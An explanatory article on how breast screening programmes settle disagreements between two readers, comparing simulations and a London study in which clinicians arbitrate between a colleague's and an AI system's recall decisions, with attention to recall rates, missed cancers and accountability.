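# When AI and a clinician disagree in double-read screening: who decides on recall, and who answers for it

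## How double reading works and what happens when two readers disagree

Screening mammography means X-raying the breasts of women who have no symptoms to look for cancer early, when treatment works better. In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Staff take two images of each breast, and most women then go back to routine screening. A few are recalled to an assessment clinic for a physical examination, more imaging and sometimes a needle biopsy, according to *Breast screening pathway requirements*, the NHS's outline of the process. Roughly four in five recalled women in England turn out not to have cancer, so recalling women too readily frightens many healthy people, while recalling too few sends some women home with a tumour.

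A reader examines the images and chooses between "recall" and "no recall". In England, readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must report at least 5,000 cases a year. Double reading means that two readers judge every woman's images. The NHS's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes it mandatory. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) notes that double reading is also standard in Europe, but that a single reader is the norm in the United States.

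The case for a second reader is that even experienced specialists differ considerably in what they detect. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covered 106,093 Dutch examinations read by eight radiologists. Reading alone, the radiologists would have caught 63.9% of the cancers on average, with individual figures ranging from 51.5% to 75.0%. Adding a second radiologist raised the average to 68.6%. In Norway, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) found that one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal in 23% of 3,024 screen-detected cancers.

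The evidence behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) suggests that, per 100,000 examinations, double reading finds 37 more cancers than single reading, is followed by 48 fewer cancers between screening rounds, and leads to 482 more recalls. Much of that evidence comes from film mammography, and the recall estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no increase. Detection and recall also depend heavily on what the programme does when its two readers disagree.

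### The rules for disagreement

A case is concordant when both readers give the same answer and discordant when only one wants a recall. The simplest rule is to recall the woman if either reader wants to. In the 99,013 Dutch examinations studied in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counting the second radiologist's recalls as well as the first's added 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

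When two readers disagree, most programmes send the case to arbitration, in which one or more clinicians review it and make the final decision on recall. In Australia a third, highly experienced reader does this, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. In Norway the two original radiologists discuss the case and call in a third only if they cannot agree. English centres choose their own method. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) drew on a trial in 46 centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group.

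England also provides the best example of how arbitration changes recall rates. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick and colleagues analysed a year of routine records from 33 centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader recalled 4.76% of them. Adding everyone whom only the second reader wanted to recall would have raised the rate to 6.19%. Arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the first reader's rate. Second readers proposed 11,562 recalls that first readers had not, and arbitration rejected 16,994 recalls in total, including more than 5,000 that first readers had proposed.

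Screening found 7,055 cancers in these women, and only the second reader had flagged 627 of them (8.9%). These cancers were generally less advanced. Of the 627, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers had flagged. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding these cancers may not always benefit the women. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that the researchers warned that some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm.

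In the same figures, about one in 18 of the flags raised only by the second reader led to a cancer diagnosis. For the first reader's flags, many of which the second reader shared, it was about one in six. An arbitrator who rejects a flag raised only by the second reader will therefore be right nearly every time, but these odds don't help identify the few flags that do point to cancer.

Some centres arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree, so whoever arbitrates can overrule two clinicians. The NHS guidance recommends arbitrating all recalls in services that recall too many women. Two English units described the change in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). The recall rate among women attending for the first time fell from 7.1% to 4.6% in Gateshead and from 12.4% to 8.4% in a unit covering West Devon and East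 Cornwall. Cancer detection did not fall in either unit. These are before-and-after audits, and Gateshead's readers were also working to a new, lower national target, so nobody can tell how much the extra arbitration contributed.

The effect of consensus discussion also depends on the exact rule. In the Dutch units that Duijm and colleagues studied, the two radiologists discussed each discordant case but recalled the woman if either still wanted to afterwards. These discussions removed only 25 of 1,473 referrals, whereas Norwegian consensus discussions dismissed about three quarters of discordant cases. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch second readers could see the first opinion, so they probably disagreed less to begin with, and because a Norwegian case goes to discussion on a score as low as "probably benign".

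In all these forms of arbitration, a case reaches the arbitrator only if someone has flagged it, so the arbitrator can prevent a needless recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

### Whether the second reader sees the first opinion

A second reading adds less if the first reader's opinion influences it. The software used in England lets centres hide that opinion from the second reader, which is known as blinding, but does not require them to. Cooper and colleagues compared 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded with 736,701 whose second reader was not. For women at their first screen whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when able to see the first opinion and 69.8% of the time when blinded. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader chose recall about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not.

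Second readers seem to copy the first reader's recalls but not their clearances. At a centre that arbitrates only when readers disagree, a copied recall sends the woman to the assessment clinic without a third person checking the decision. Centres that blinded the second reader recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%), with no clear difference in cancers found. But first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier opinion to sway them, so part of the gap must come from other differences between the centres.

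In north-east Scotland, the second reader may choose to look at the first reader's opinion, and the arbitrator sees both opinions. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers there agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were. They saw no effect on recall or detection rates, but they could have missed an effect because they had only 11 readers and no data on cancers that emerged later.

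### How to tell whether a decision was right

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it does not recall. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled people who turn out to have cancer, which was about 21% in the study of 805,206 women. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, which was 8.8 in the same study.

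A programme can work out the positive predictive value and the detection rate soon after screening, because recalled women have tests. Women who are not recalled have no such tests, so a missed cancer comes to light later, either as an interval cancer, diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or as a next-round cancer, found at the following screen. The English total of 7,055 therefore leaves out any cancer that an arbitrator wrongly dismissed. A rule that dismissed more cases would reduce recalls at once, but the cancers it missed would take years to show up.

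In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues followed up 30,242 examinations that had been dismissed after a consensus discussion. Within two years, 117 of the women had an interval cancer, and the next screening round found cancer in another 277, so most dismissals were right. But the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high as for women both radiologists had cleared, and dismissed cases accounted for 12.8% of all interval cancers. Of the interval cancers that followed a dismissal, 42% had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 22% of cancers detected by screening.

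Some interval cancers start growing after the last screen, so not all of them are reading errors. About 6,000 women a year in England develop an interval cancer. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that when the earlier mammograms for 100 such cancers are reviewed, typically 80 show no sign of cancer, 13 show a sign that most readers would have missed, and 7 show one that most would have caught.

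A study's sensitivity figure also means something different depending on whether it counts these later cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the first large test of arbitration with AI, in London, put the sensitivity of ordinary double reading at 48.0% because it included cancers that emerged up to 39 months after the screen. For the same readings, sensitivity was 92.6% when only the cancers that screening had originally detected were counted.

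### Where AI can come in

An AI system for mammography gives each examination a score and flags it for recall if the score is above a threshold, called the operating point. Lowering the operating point produces more flags, both right and wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and sorted the uses of AI into second reader, triage and on-screen prompt. Some programmes have also tried AI as an extra reader after two clinicians. Each of these uses leads to a different kind of disagreement.

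With AI as second reader, one clinician and the AI system each judge the images. The clinician may recommend a recall that AI does not, or there may be an AI-only flag, meaning a case that AI flags for recall and no clinician reader has flagged. Usually another clinician or a consensus group settles the disagreement. In one variant, described in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the AI result counts only when it matches the first reader's. Otherwise a second clinician reads the case, as in ordinary double reading. Across the studies of AI as second reader, Sossavi and colleagues found that it detected about as many cancers as double reading by two clinicians. The effect on recalls varied between studies, which they attribute to the arbitration rules and the operating points. Their pooled estimate was 12% more recalls, with a margin of error from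 10% fewer to 39% more. They also warn that arbitration may take up the reading time saved.

When AI is used as an extra reader, its result is considered only after the clinicians have finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two clinicians read every case without seeing the AI result, and a third decided if they differed. If the outcome was "no recall" but AI had flagged the case, a panel of senior readers reviewed it again. The only disagreement this adds is over cases that AI alone flagged, where the human decision not to recall would otherwise have been final.

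Triage uses the AI score to decide how many clinicians read a case, which matters here mainly because it can prevent disagreements from arising. If a low score means one reader instead of two, there is no second reader to object. Some schemes clear the lowest-scoring cases without a clinician, or recall the highest-scoring ones automatically, so no reader can disagree with the AI.

When AI is used as a prompt, it marks suspicious areas on the screen while the clinician reads, but it has no vote on recall. If the clinician dismisses a mark, no rule sends the case to arbitration. The prompted clinician is in much the same position as an unblinded second reader, so there is reason to expect some copying of the AI's judgments.

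### Who answers for the decision

"Accountability" can mean at least four things here, and even without AI they tend to fall to different people.

In England, the two readers decide whether to recall a woman when their agreement settles the case, and an arbitrator or panel decides when it does not. The NHS pathway document calls the reader who reports a result "directly responsible" for it. After a recall, a named clinician, the responsible assessor, oversees the woman's tests. It is harder to hold any one person responsible for a group decision, although the NHS suggests that an experienced reader should lead a panel that includes newcomers.

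When a woman develops an interval cancer, radiologists review her earlier images, and *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* sets out her right to know what they concluded. If they judge the earlier reading unsatisfactory, *Breast screening: interval cancer pathway* (2024) requires the service to apply the duty of candour, a legal obligation to be open with patients when care has gone wrong. Explaining the decision is a separate job from making it, and she may well hear the explanation from someone who never read her mammogram. A dismissed flag makes that conversation harder because the record shows that one reader saw something, and a stored AI-only flag would have the same effect.

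Readers and arbitrators are also professionally answerable for their competence. The director of breast screening approves each arbitrator and reviews their results every year. Readers whose figures differ too much from their colleagues' may have to retrain. For serious failings, a clinician's professional regulator can restrict or end their right to practise.

If a claim over a missed cancer succeeds, the compensation may come from a hospital or an insurer rather than from the reader who made the mistake. If AI took part in the reading, its manufacturer might also have to pay.

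## Simulations: the same mammograms under different rules

Most of the early evidence on replacing a reader with AI came from simulations. Researchers ran an AI system on mammograms that two clinicians had read years earlier, then worked out what the programme would have decided if AI had been one of the two readers. Because cancer registries record who was later diagnosed, a simulation can cover hundreds of thousands of women without putting any of them at risk. But when AI flagged a woman whom both clinicians had cleared, no arbitrator had reviewed her case, so the researchers had to assume what the arbitrator would have decided. The main simulations date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the live results, and their headline figures are dated, but they still show most clearly how much an assumption about arbitration can change the result.

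### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Suppose one clinician and one AI system read every case. Among women who have cancer, let $a$ be the share that both readers flag, $h$ the share that only the clinician flags and $m$ the share that only AI flags. Neither reader flags the rest. Let $r_h$ be the chance that arbitration recalls a woman with cancer whom only the clinician flagged, and $r_m$ the same chance for an AI-only flag. If a recall stands whenever both readers agree on it, then

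$$\text{sensitivity} = a + h\,r_h + m\,r_m$$

The share of women without cancer who are recalled has the same form, $a' + h'r'_h + m'r'_m$, where the primes mark the values for these women. A good arbitrator has high values of $r$ for women with cancer and low values for everyone else.

The simpler rules for disagreement are special cases. "Recall if either reader flags" sets $r_h$ and $r_m$ to 1 for all women, and "recall only if both flag" sets them to 0. If the clinician's "no" is final, $r_m$ is 0 and $r_h$ can take any value. If $r_h$ is then 1, the AI has no effect on recall. The reverse ($r_h = 0$, $r_m = 1$) is equivalent to the AI reading alone.

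In this example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. The clinician and AI both flag 60 of them, the clinician alone flags 12, AI alone flags 12, and neither flags 16. Among the 9,900 women without cancer, both flag 100, the clinician alone flags 250, and AI alone flags 700. Arbitrators recall 75% of the women with cancer flagged only by the clinician and 50% of those flagged only by AI. For women without cancer, they recall 30% of those flagged only by the clinician and 10% of those flagged only by AI.

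| Rule (invented figures) | Cancers recalled, of 100 | Needless recalls | Total recalls | Cases to arbitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either flags | 84 | 1,050 | 1,134 | 0 |
| Recall only if both flag | 60 | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| Clinician's "no" is final; arbitrate clinician-only flags | 69 | 175 | 244 | 262 |
| Arbitrate every disagreement | 75 | 245 | 320 | 974 |

Total recalls differ sevenfold between rows, even though the readers and the operating point are the same in each. Arbitrating AI-only flags finds six more cancers than ignoring them, but it also leads to 70 more needless recalls and gives the arbitrators 712 more cases to review.

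A researcher with old mammograms and a new AI system can measure $a$, $h$ and $m$ directly. The old records provide very little evidence about $r_m$, but they provide some about $r_h$, because programmes have always arbitrated flags that only one clinician raised.

### Borrowing the old decisions

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest of these simulations, on 275,900 cases from three centres in England and one in Hungary. The AI system was Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, some of whose staff were co-authors. The simulation paired Mia's decision with the first reader's original decision. When the two disagreed, it used the result of the original arbitration if there had been one, and otherwise the second reader's opinion.

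Under this rule, an AI-only flag could lead to a recall only if the original second reader had also flagged the woman and an arbitrator had then recalled her. The first reader had, by definition, said "no recall". If the second reader had said "recall", an arbitrator had decided, and the simulation copied that decision. If the second reader had also said "no recall", there was no arbitration to copy, and the simulation took the second reader's decision as final. $r_m$ was therefore zero by construction for every woman whom both clinicians had cleared, and these are the women for whom a different kind of reader might have been most useful.

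Mia flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers in the data, while the first readers flagged 26. The simulated programme recalled only 27 of those 111 women. It also recalled 37 of the 177 women whose next-round cancers Mia had flagged. Among women screened in 2015, for whom follow-up was more complete, it recalled 4 of the 34 whose interval cancers Mia had flagged.

At the English centres, Mia flagged about one in ten women without cancer, at least twice the first readers' rate. The simulated recall rate still stayed at 3.8% because, under the same rule, the borrowed decisions overruled nearly all the extra flags. Detection there fell from 8.8 to 8.6 cancers per 1,000. In Hungary, recalls fell from 9.2% to 7.8%, and detection from 7.7 to 7.6 per 1,000. Sharma and colleagues classed all these detection results as non-inferior to ordinary double reading, using a margin that allows a relative loss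 of up to 10%.

They also argue that their detection figures are probably a lower bound, because some women whom Mia flagged may have had undiagnosed cancers, which the simulation counted as false alarms, and because arbitrators are better than second readers at spotting cancer. Both points are fair, but the method also assumes that an arbitrator who upheld a colleague's flag would have upheld the same flag from AI, which may be too generous. In a trial reported by Radiology Business in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust a human opinion as an AI one. The recall figures are probably too low as well, because arbitrators who act on AI-only flags to find more cancers will also recall more healthy women.

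Arbitration rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%. Sharma and colleagues estimated that clinicians' workload would fall by 44.8% if arbitrating a case takes as long as an ordinary reading, and by 30.0% if it takes four times as long. By the same arithmetic, the saving would disappear if each arbitration took about eleven times as much clinician time as an ordinary reading. That is a lot, but it is more plausible where several people sit on a panel. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate the arbitration burden.

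### Calling in a second clinician before the arbitrator

One response to the extra arbitration was to count AI's answer only when it matches the first reader's and have a second clinician read the other cases. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated this rule on 280,594 cases. Human second readings fell by 87%, and 2% of cases went to arbitration, compared with 13% when AI was an independent second reader.

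Under this scheme, an AI-only flag leads to a recall only if the second clinician also flags the woman and the arbitrator then upholds the flag, because the first reader has already said no. In the formula, $r_m$ is therefore the product of those two chances. A clinician-only flag usually needs only the second clinician's agreement. The scheme is therefore close to ordinary double reading, except that the second reading is skipped when AI agrees with the first reader. It preserves the quality of human double reading fairly safely, but it can't do much to find the cancers that clinicians overlook.

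The simulation reused second opinions that clinicians had formed while reading every case. Under the new scheme, second readers would see only the 13% of cases on which AI and the first reader disagreed, and the study calls for research on how that would affect them. Blinding would also become harder, because a second reader who could see that the first reader had cleared a woman would know that AI had flagged her.

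### Trying out every possible arbitrator

Researchers in Western Australia first simulated arbitration by reusing past decisions, and later replaced those decisions with a range of assumptions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023) covered 108,970 consecutive mammograms from the state's screening programme. The AI system's sensitivity was about the same as a radiologist's (67% against 68%), but it flagged 19% of women without cancer, compared with 3% for the radiologists. With AI as one of the two readers, the simulated programme recalled 3.14% of women instead of 3.38% and found 6.37 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.97. Replacing a radiologist with AI therefore seemed to reduce cancer detection. However, AI had also flagged interval cancers that the radiologists had not found, at 0.72 per 1,000, and few of these could lead to recall in a simulation that reused past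 arbitration decisions.

The follow-up, *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), simulated arbitration for the 20,120 screens on which the radiologist and AI disagreed and no real arbitration had taken place. The researchers assigned recall decisions at random, with probabilities that they varied, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. If the simulated arbitrators recalled every woman with cancer, detection reached 7.30 per 1,000. The same mammograms and AI system therefore gave a detection rate clearly below the real programme's 6.97 or above it, depending only on what the researchers assumed about arbitrators.

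They then calculated how good the arbitrators would need to be. The two original radiologists had agreed on all 20,120 screens, so the screen-detected cancers in this group were ones AI had missed, and nearly all the interval cancers were ones only AI had flagged. If arbitrators recalled all the women with screen-detected cancers, they would also have to recall at least 63% of those with interval cancers for detection to exceed the existing programme's with more than 95% probability. If they recalled only 80% of the women with screen-detected cancers, they would have to recall at least 91% of those with interval cancers. Recalling more than 6.5% of the women without cancer would push the recall rate above the existing programme's.

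This standard is demanding because arbitrators would have to recall most of the women whose cancers two radiologists had missed, while clearing at least 93% of the healthy women in the same group. The study can't show whether real arbitrators would manage this, because the researchers chose its probabilities instead of measuring them in people reading mammograms.

### Five pathways in Victoria

A simulation from the Australian state of Victoria, published in 2024, took a much more optimistic view of arbitration. It used 149,105 screening episodes and an AI system that the research group had built itself, and compared five arrangements with ordinary double reading:

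- AI reads alone.
- A single clinician reads with AI's advice.
- AI replaces one of the first two readers, and a third reader settles disagreements.
- AI recalls the highest-scoring cases and clears the lowest-scoring ones by itself, and clinicians double-read the rest.
- AI sends the lowest-scoring 90% of cases to a single clinician and the rest to double reading.

The table gives the results when AI does not influence the clinicians' judgments, so it leaves out the single clinician who reads with AI's advice.

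| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| AI replaces one reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI decides the extremes | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI chooses one reader or two | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

When AI replaced one reader, the simulated programme found 33 more cancers and made 354 fewer needless recalls. In the past, Victoria's third readers had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer who reached them and 43.7% of those without. The simulation applied these rates to every disagreement, whichever reader had wanted to recall the woman, so $r_h$ and $r_m$ were both 0.975 for women with cancer.

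This is almost the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues assumed for AI-only flags. The Victorian researchers objected to reusing an old first or second reader as arbitrator because two readers often miss the same difficult cancers. They are right, but this is also a reason to doubt their own figure. Third readers recalled 97.5% of cancers in cases that at least one clinician had found suspicious. A cancer that only AI flagged may be hard for clinicians to see even when someone points to it, and the old records don't show that a third reader would recall 97.5% of those.

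The simulation also modelled automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. If an arbitrator who disagrees with AI defers to it a fraction $p$ of the time, whether or not AI is right, $r_h$ falls to $(1-p)\,r_h$ and $r_m$ rises to $r_m + p\,(1-r_m)$. With $p = 1$, this is equivalent to AI reading alone. If both rates start at 0.975, deferring to AI can catch almost no extra cancers, because the arbitrator already recalls nearly all of those that only AI flagged, but it can miss many that only the clinician flagged.

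Sensitivity stayed at or above that of ordinary double reading until arbitrators deferred to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements. The researchers took this as evidence that the arrangement is robust. But the margin depends on the same 97.5%, and it would be smaller with a less receptive arbitrator. The harm from automation bias also depends on the AI system's operating point. In the invented example above, where the AI raises many false flags, arbitrators who deferred 30% of the time would miss only about one more cancer, but needless recalls would rise from 245 to about 410.

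The results differed for the other arrangements. When AI chose between one reader and two, clinicians who changed their minds only when AI was right could match ordinary double reading by accepting 15% of its corrections. If they changed their minds only when AI was wrong, sensitivity could fall to about 73%. For a clinician reading alone, even indiscriminate deference to AI helped, because this system outperformed the average reader. The simulation used assumed values of $p$ from 0 to 0.5, and experiments are needed to measure how often clinicians really give way.

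AI did best on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for a clinician to compare. In that group, AI reading alone outperformed ordinary double reading. The neighbouring state of New South Wales has since begun using AI with first-time attendees. According to Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, its programme is replacing one of the two initial radiologists with software for all first screens, after a staged rollout in which callbacks fell by 20%.

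### Why the recall rates differ so much

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a newer simulation that stopped before arbitration instead of guessing its outcome. They tested Google's AI system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. Replacing the second reader with AI raised detection to 10.2 cancers per 1,000, from 8.5 or 8.7 depending on the service's arbitration policy. The AI arrangement found 231 cancers that two clinicians had missed and missed 40 that they had found. These are counts before arbitration, so 10.2 per 1,000 is the most that this arrangement could detect. When Warren and colleagues had clinicians arbitrate, the clinicians overruled some of AI's correct flags along with the false ones.

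Kelly and colleagues found that arbitration readings would rise by 60%. In Victoria the increase was only 12%, while in Western Australia arbitrations roughly quadrupled. Most of this difference comes from $m'$, the share of women without cancer whom only the AI flags, which depends on the AI's operating point. The Victorian system flagged 4% of women without cancer, Google's about 6% and the Western Australian one 19%.

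A threshold that works on old images may also fail on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at two London services in 2023, with thresholds based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar correction in Hungary, when AI became an extra reader in routine screening. Raising the threshold cut the share of cases flagged for further review from 11.2% to 7.4%.

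The January 2026 meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues compares results by how AI was integrated into screening. In the five studies that used AI for triage, detection was about the same as in the usual process and recalls were 11% lower, with a margin of error from 4% to 18%. Initial readings fell by 44% to 63% in four of these studies and by 19% in the other. On-screen prompts seemed to increase detection by 31%, but that estimate comes from only two before-and-after comparisons and is compatible with a 10% decrease.

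The six studies of AI as second reader differed most in their recall results, which is why their pooled estimate of 12% more recalls is so imprecise. The biggest outlier is a German study in which women were recalled if either AI or the radiologist flagged them, with no consensus discussion. Its recall rate was 25.5%, compared with 13.4% for ordinary reading. Sossavi and colleagues note that this was an upper limit and that the local population was unusual, but the formula also predicts a large increase when $r_h$ and $r_m$ are both 1.

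The next highest result came from Denmark, where *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested one AI system at two sensitivity settings. Sossavi and colleagues pooled the result from the more sensitive setting, at which the simulated programme recalled 3.36% of women, about a quarter more than the 2.70% under ordinary double reading. At the stricter setting, the programme recalled 2.71% but detected 5.13 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.53 at the more sensitive setting and 5.74 for the two clinicians. In the remaining four studies, recalls were level with double reading or up to 7% lower.

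One of those four entries looks wrong. For Sharma and colleagues' study, the meta-analysis lists 7,725 recalls both with and without AI, but the recall rates in the original paper imply about 15,000 without AI and 14,000 with it. Correcting the entry would probably lower the pooled estimate slightly. A larger problem is that three of the six studies, including the two biggest, used the original arbitration or the original second reader's opinion to settle disagreements. Only one of the six, a trial in Stockholm, had clinicians discuss the cases that only the AI had flagged and decide whom to recall.

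## London: pairs of clinicians arbitrate between a colleague and AI

Researchers running the simulations had to guess what arbitrators would do with a woman whom only AI had flagged. Warren and colleagues showed such cases to clinicians and recorded their decisions. Their study came out in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 alongside the simulation by Kelly and colleagues. Both studies are part of AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening), a research programme run by Google, NHS trusts and universities. Public money paid for the research, but Google made the AI system and employed several of the co-authors.

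### Running the arbitration again

The researchers took mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI system could not process, for example because of breast implants or because there were not exactly the standard four images, and another 44 whose records were incomplete or conflicting. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months of the screen.

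Every woman's case then went through two versions of double reading. One used the decisions of the two clinicians who had originally read her mammograms, and the other replaced the second clinician's decision with AI's. Whenever the centre's own rule called for arbitration, a pair of clinicians reviewed the case afresh. The researchers didn't reuse the old arbitration results for either version, so that the same group of people settled the disagreements in both under the same conditions.

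Centre 1 arbitrated only discordant cases, while centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 followed readings by two clinicians and 5,283 followed readings by a clinician and AI.

The 22 arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, with 13.5 years of experience on average. Only one had used AI before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed AI's decision and the right answer. They then arbitrated in pairs, outside working hours, and agreed on each decision.

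For each case, the pair first looked at the current mammograms and, if the woman had attended before, those from the previous round. They then saw the two readers' opinions. A clinician's opinion came on paper, with any notes and sketches of suspicious areas. AI's output came as a copy of the mammograms with a box around each area it had marked. The boxes carried no scores, so the arbitrators could not tell whether an area had scored just above the operating point or far above it. The AI system had not analysed the earlier mammograms.

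### Overall accuracy hardly changed

With AI as the second reader, sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2%, compared with 48.0% when both readers were clinicians. Specificity was 96.8%, compared with 96.5%. Of the 723 women who had cancer, about 356 were recalled with AI and about 347 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Sensitivity is close to 50% because the 723 cancers include 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers, which the researchers counted to see whether AI could lead to earlier diagnosis. The original screening found only the other 352, so arbitrators who exactly reproduced those original decisions would have had a sensitivity of 48.7%. For the 352 cancers found at the original screen, sensitivity was 92.3% with AI and 92.6% without.

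The researchers had decided in advance to call the version with AI non-inferior if they could rule out a fall of more than five percentage points in sensitivity or specificity, and it passed on both. A five-point fall in sensitivity would have meant missing 36 more cancers, and the margin of error extends only to about five more. The five-point margin was very loose for specificity, because it would have allowed about 2,240 extra needless recalls when ordinary double reading produced only about 1,570 in total. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have set a tighter margin. The loose margin didn't affect the result here, because needless recalls fell slightly, but another AI system could meet the same standard and still more than double them.

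### How each centre's rule affected the workload

AI halved the number of initial readings at both centres. The reduction was 46% after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process, since they would still need two clinicians. The effect on arbitration depended heavily on the local rule.

| | Centre 1 (discordant cases only): two clinicians | Centre 1: clinician and AI | Centre 2 (every proposed recall): two clinicians | Centre 2: clinician and AI |
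|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial readings by clinicians | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Recall rate | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

Arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1 and by 22% at centre 2 because the centres' rules automatically sent the extra cases to arbitration. Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026), a news report on the study, attributed the increase to doctors finding AI harder to trust. That can't be right, because the first readers had given their opinions years earlier, without AI.

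When the two readers at centre 1 agree less often, more cases go to arbitration. The published figures imply that about 750 women there went straight to the assessment clinic when both readers were clinicians, but only about 360 when AI was the second reader. This may be partly because the second clinicians at both centres could see the first opinion and copied some recalls, whereas AI formed its opinion independently. AI also raised more new flags than the second clinician had. At centre 2, arbitrators already saw every flag, so only the rise in the total number of flagged women added work. Clinicians there already flagged women more freely, presumably because they knew that arbitrators would check every recall, so the rise was fairly small.

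Accuracy clearly improved only at centre 1, where recalls fell and specificity rose. Much of this improvement probably came from extra arbitration rather than from AI's readings. When AI was the second reader, arbitrators reviewed hundreds of proposed recalls that two clinicians would have settled between themselves. At centre 2, where arbitrators reviewed every proposed recall whether the second reader was AI or a clinician, AI made no difference to specificity. But reviewing every proposed recall also gives arbitrators more chances to dismiss cancers. Even with two clinicians as readers, centre 2's arbitrators dismissed about 18 of the 183 cancers that the original screening had found, while centre 1's dismissed about 8 of 169.

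Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2 if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Kelly and colleagues use the same ratio and trace it to British timings that Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson published in 2005, which averaged 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a radiologist's single reading.

The denominator for the 36% and 44% savings is also incomplete, because it counts the time spent on initial readings but not the time that the centres already spent on arbitration. With that time included, the savings are about 33% and 34%, and centre 2's apparent advantage nearly disappears. Kelly and colleagues included it and found a saving of 32% across five services. Even if an arbitration took ten times as long as a reading, the savings in London would be about 19% and 24%, so the conclusion that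 AI saves time looks fairly safe.

In some services radiographers do initial readings but not arbitrations, so replacing a reader with AI would save radiographers' time but give more work to the senior staff who arbitrate. At centre 1 their caseload would be 2.4 times as large. A service could choose a stricter operating point to prevent this. In their silent run at the same two services, Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. But the AI would then also flag fewer of the cancers that clinicians overlook.

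### The lost chance of earlier detection

Before arbitration, AI seemed to offer much earlier diagnosis for some women. Either AI or the first clinician had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, while two clinicians had flagged only 15.4% and 12.8%. After arbitration, the figures with AI fell to 8.8% and 8.1%, not far above the 5.9% and 5.5% for two clinicians. The table gives the approximate numbers of women, calculated from the published percentages.

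| Cancers | Total | Two clinicians: flagged by either | Two clinicians: recalled after arbitration | Clinician and AI: flagged by either | Clinician and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Using AI added 73 flags for women whose cancers emerged later, and ten more of these women were recalled after arbitration. The gain in recalls was even smaller at centre 2, where using AI raised the number of flagged interval and next-round cancers from 29 to 63 and the number recalled from 14 to 15.

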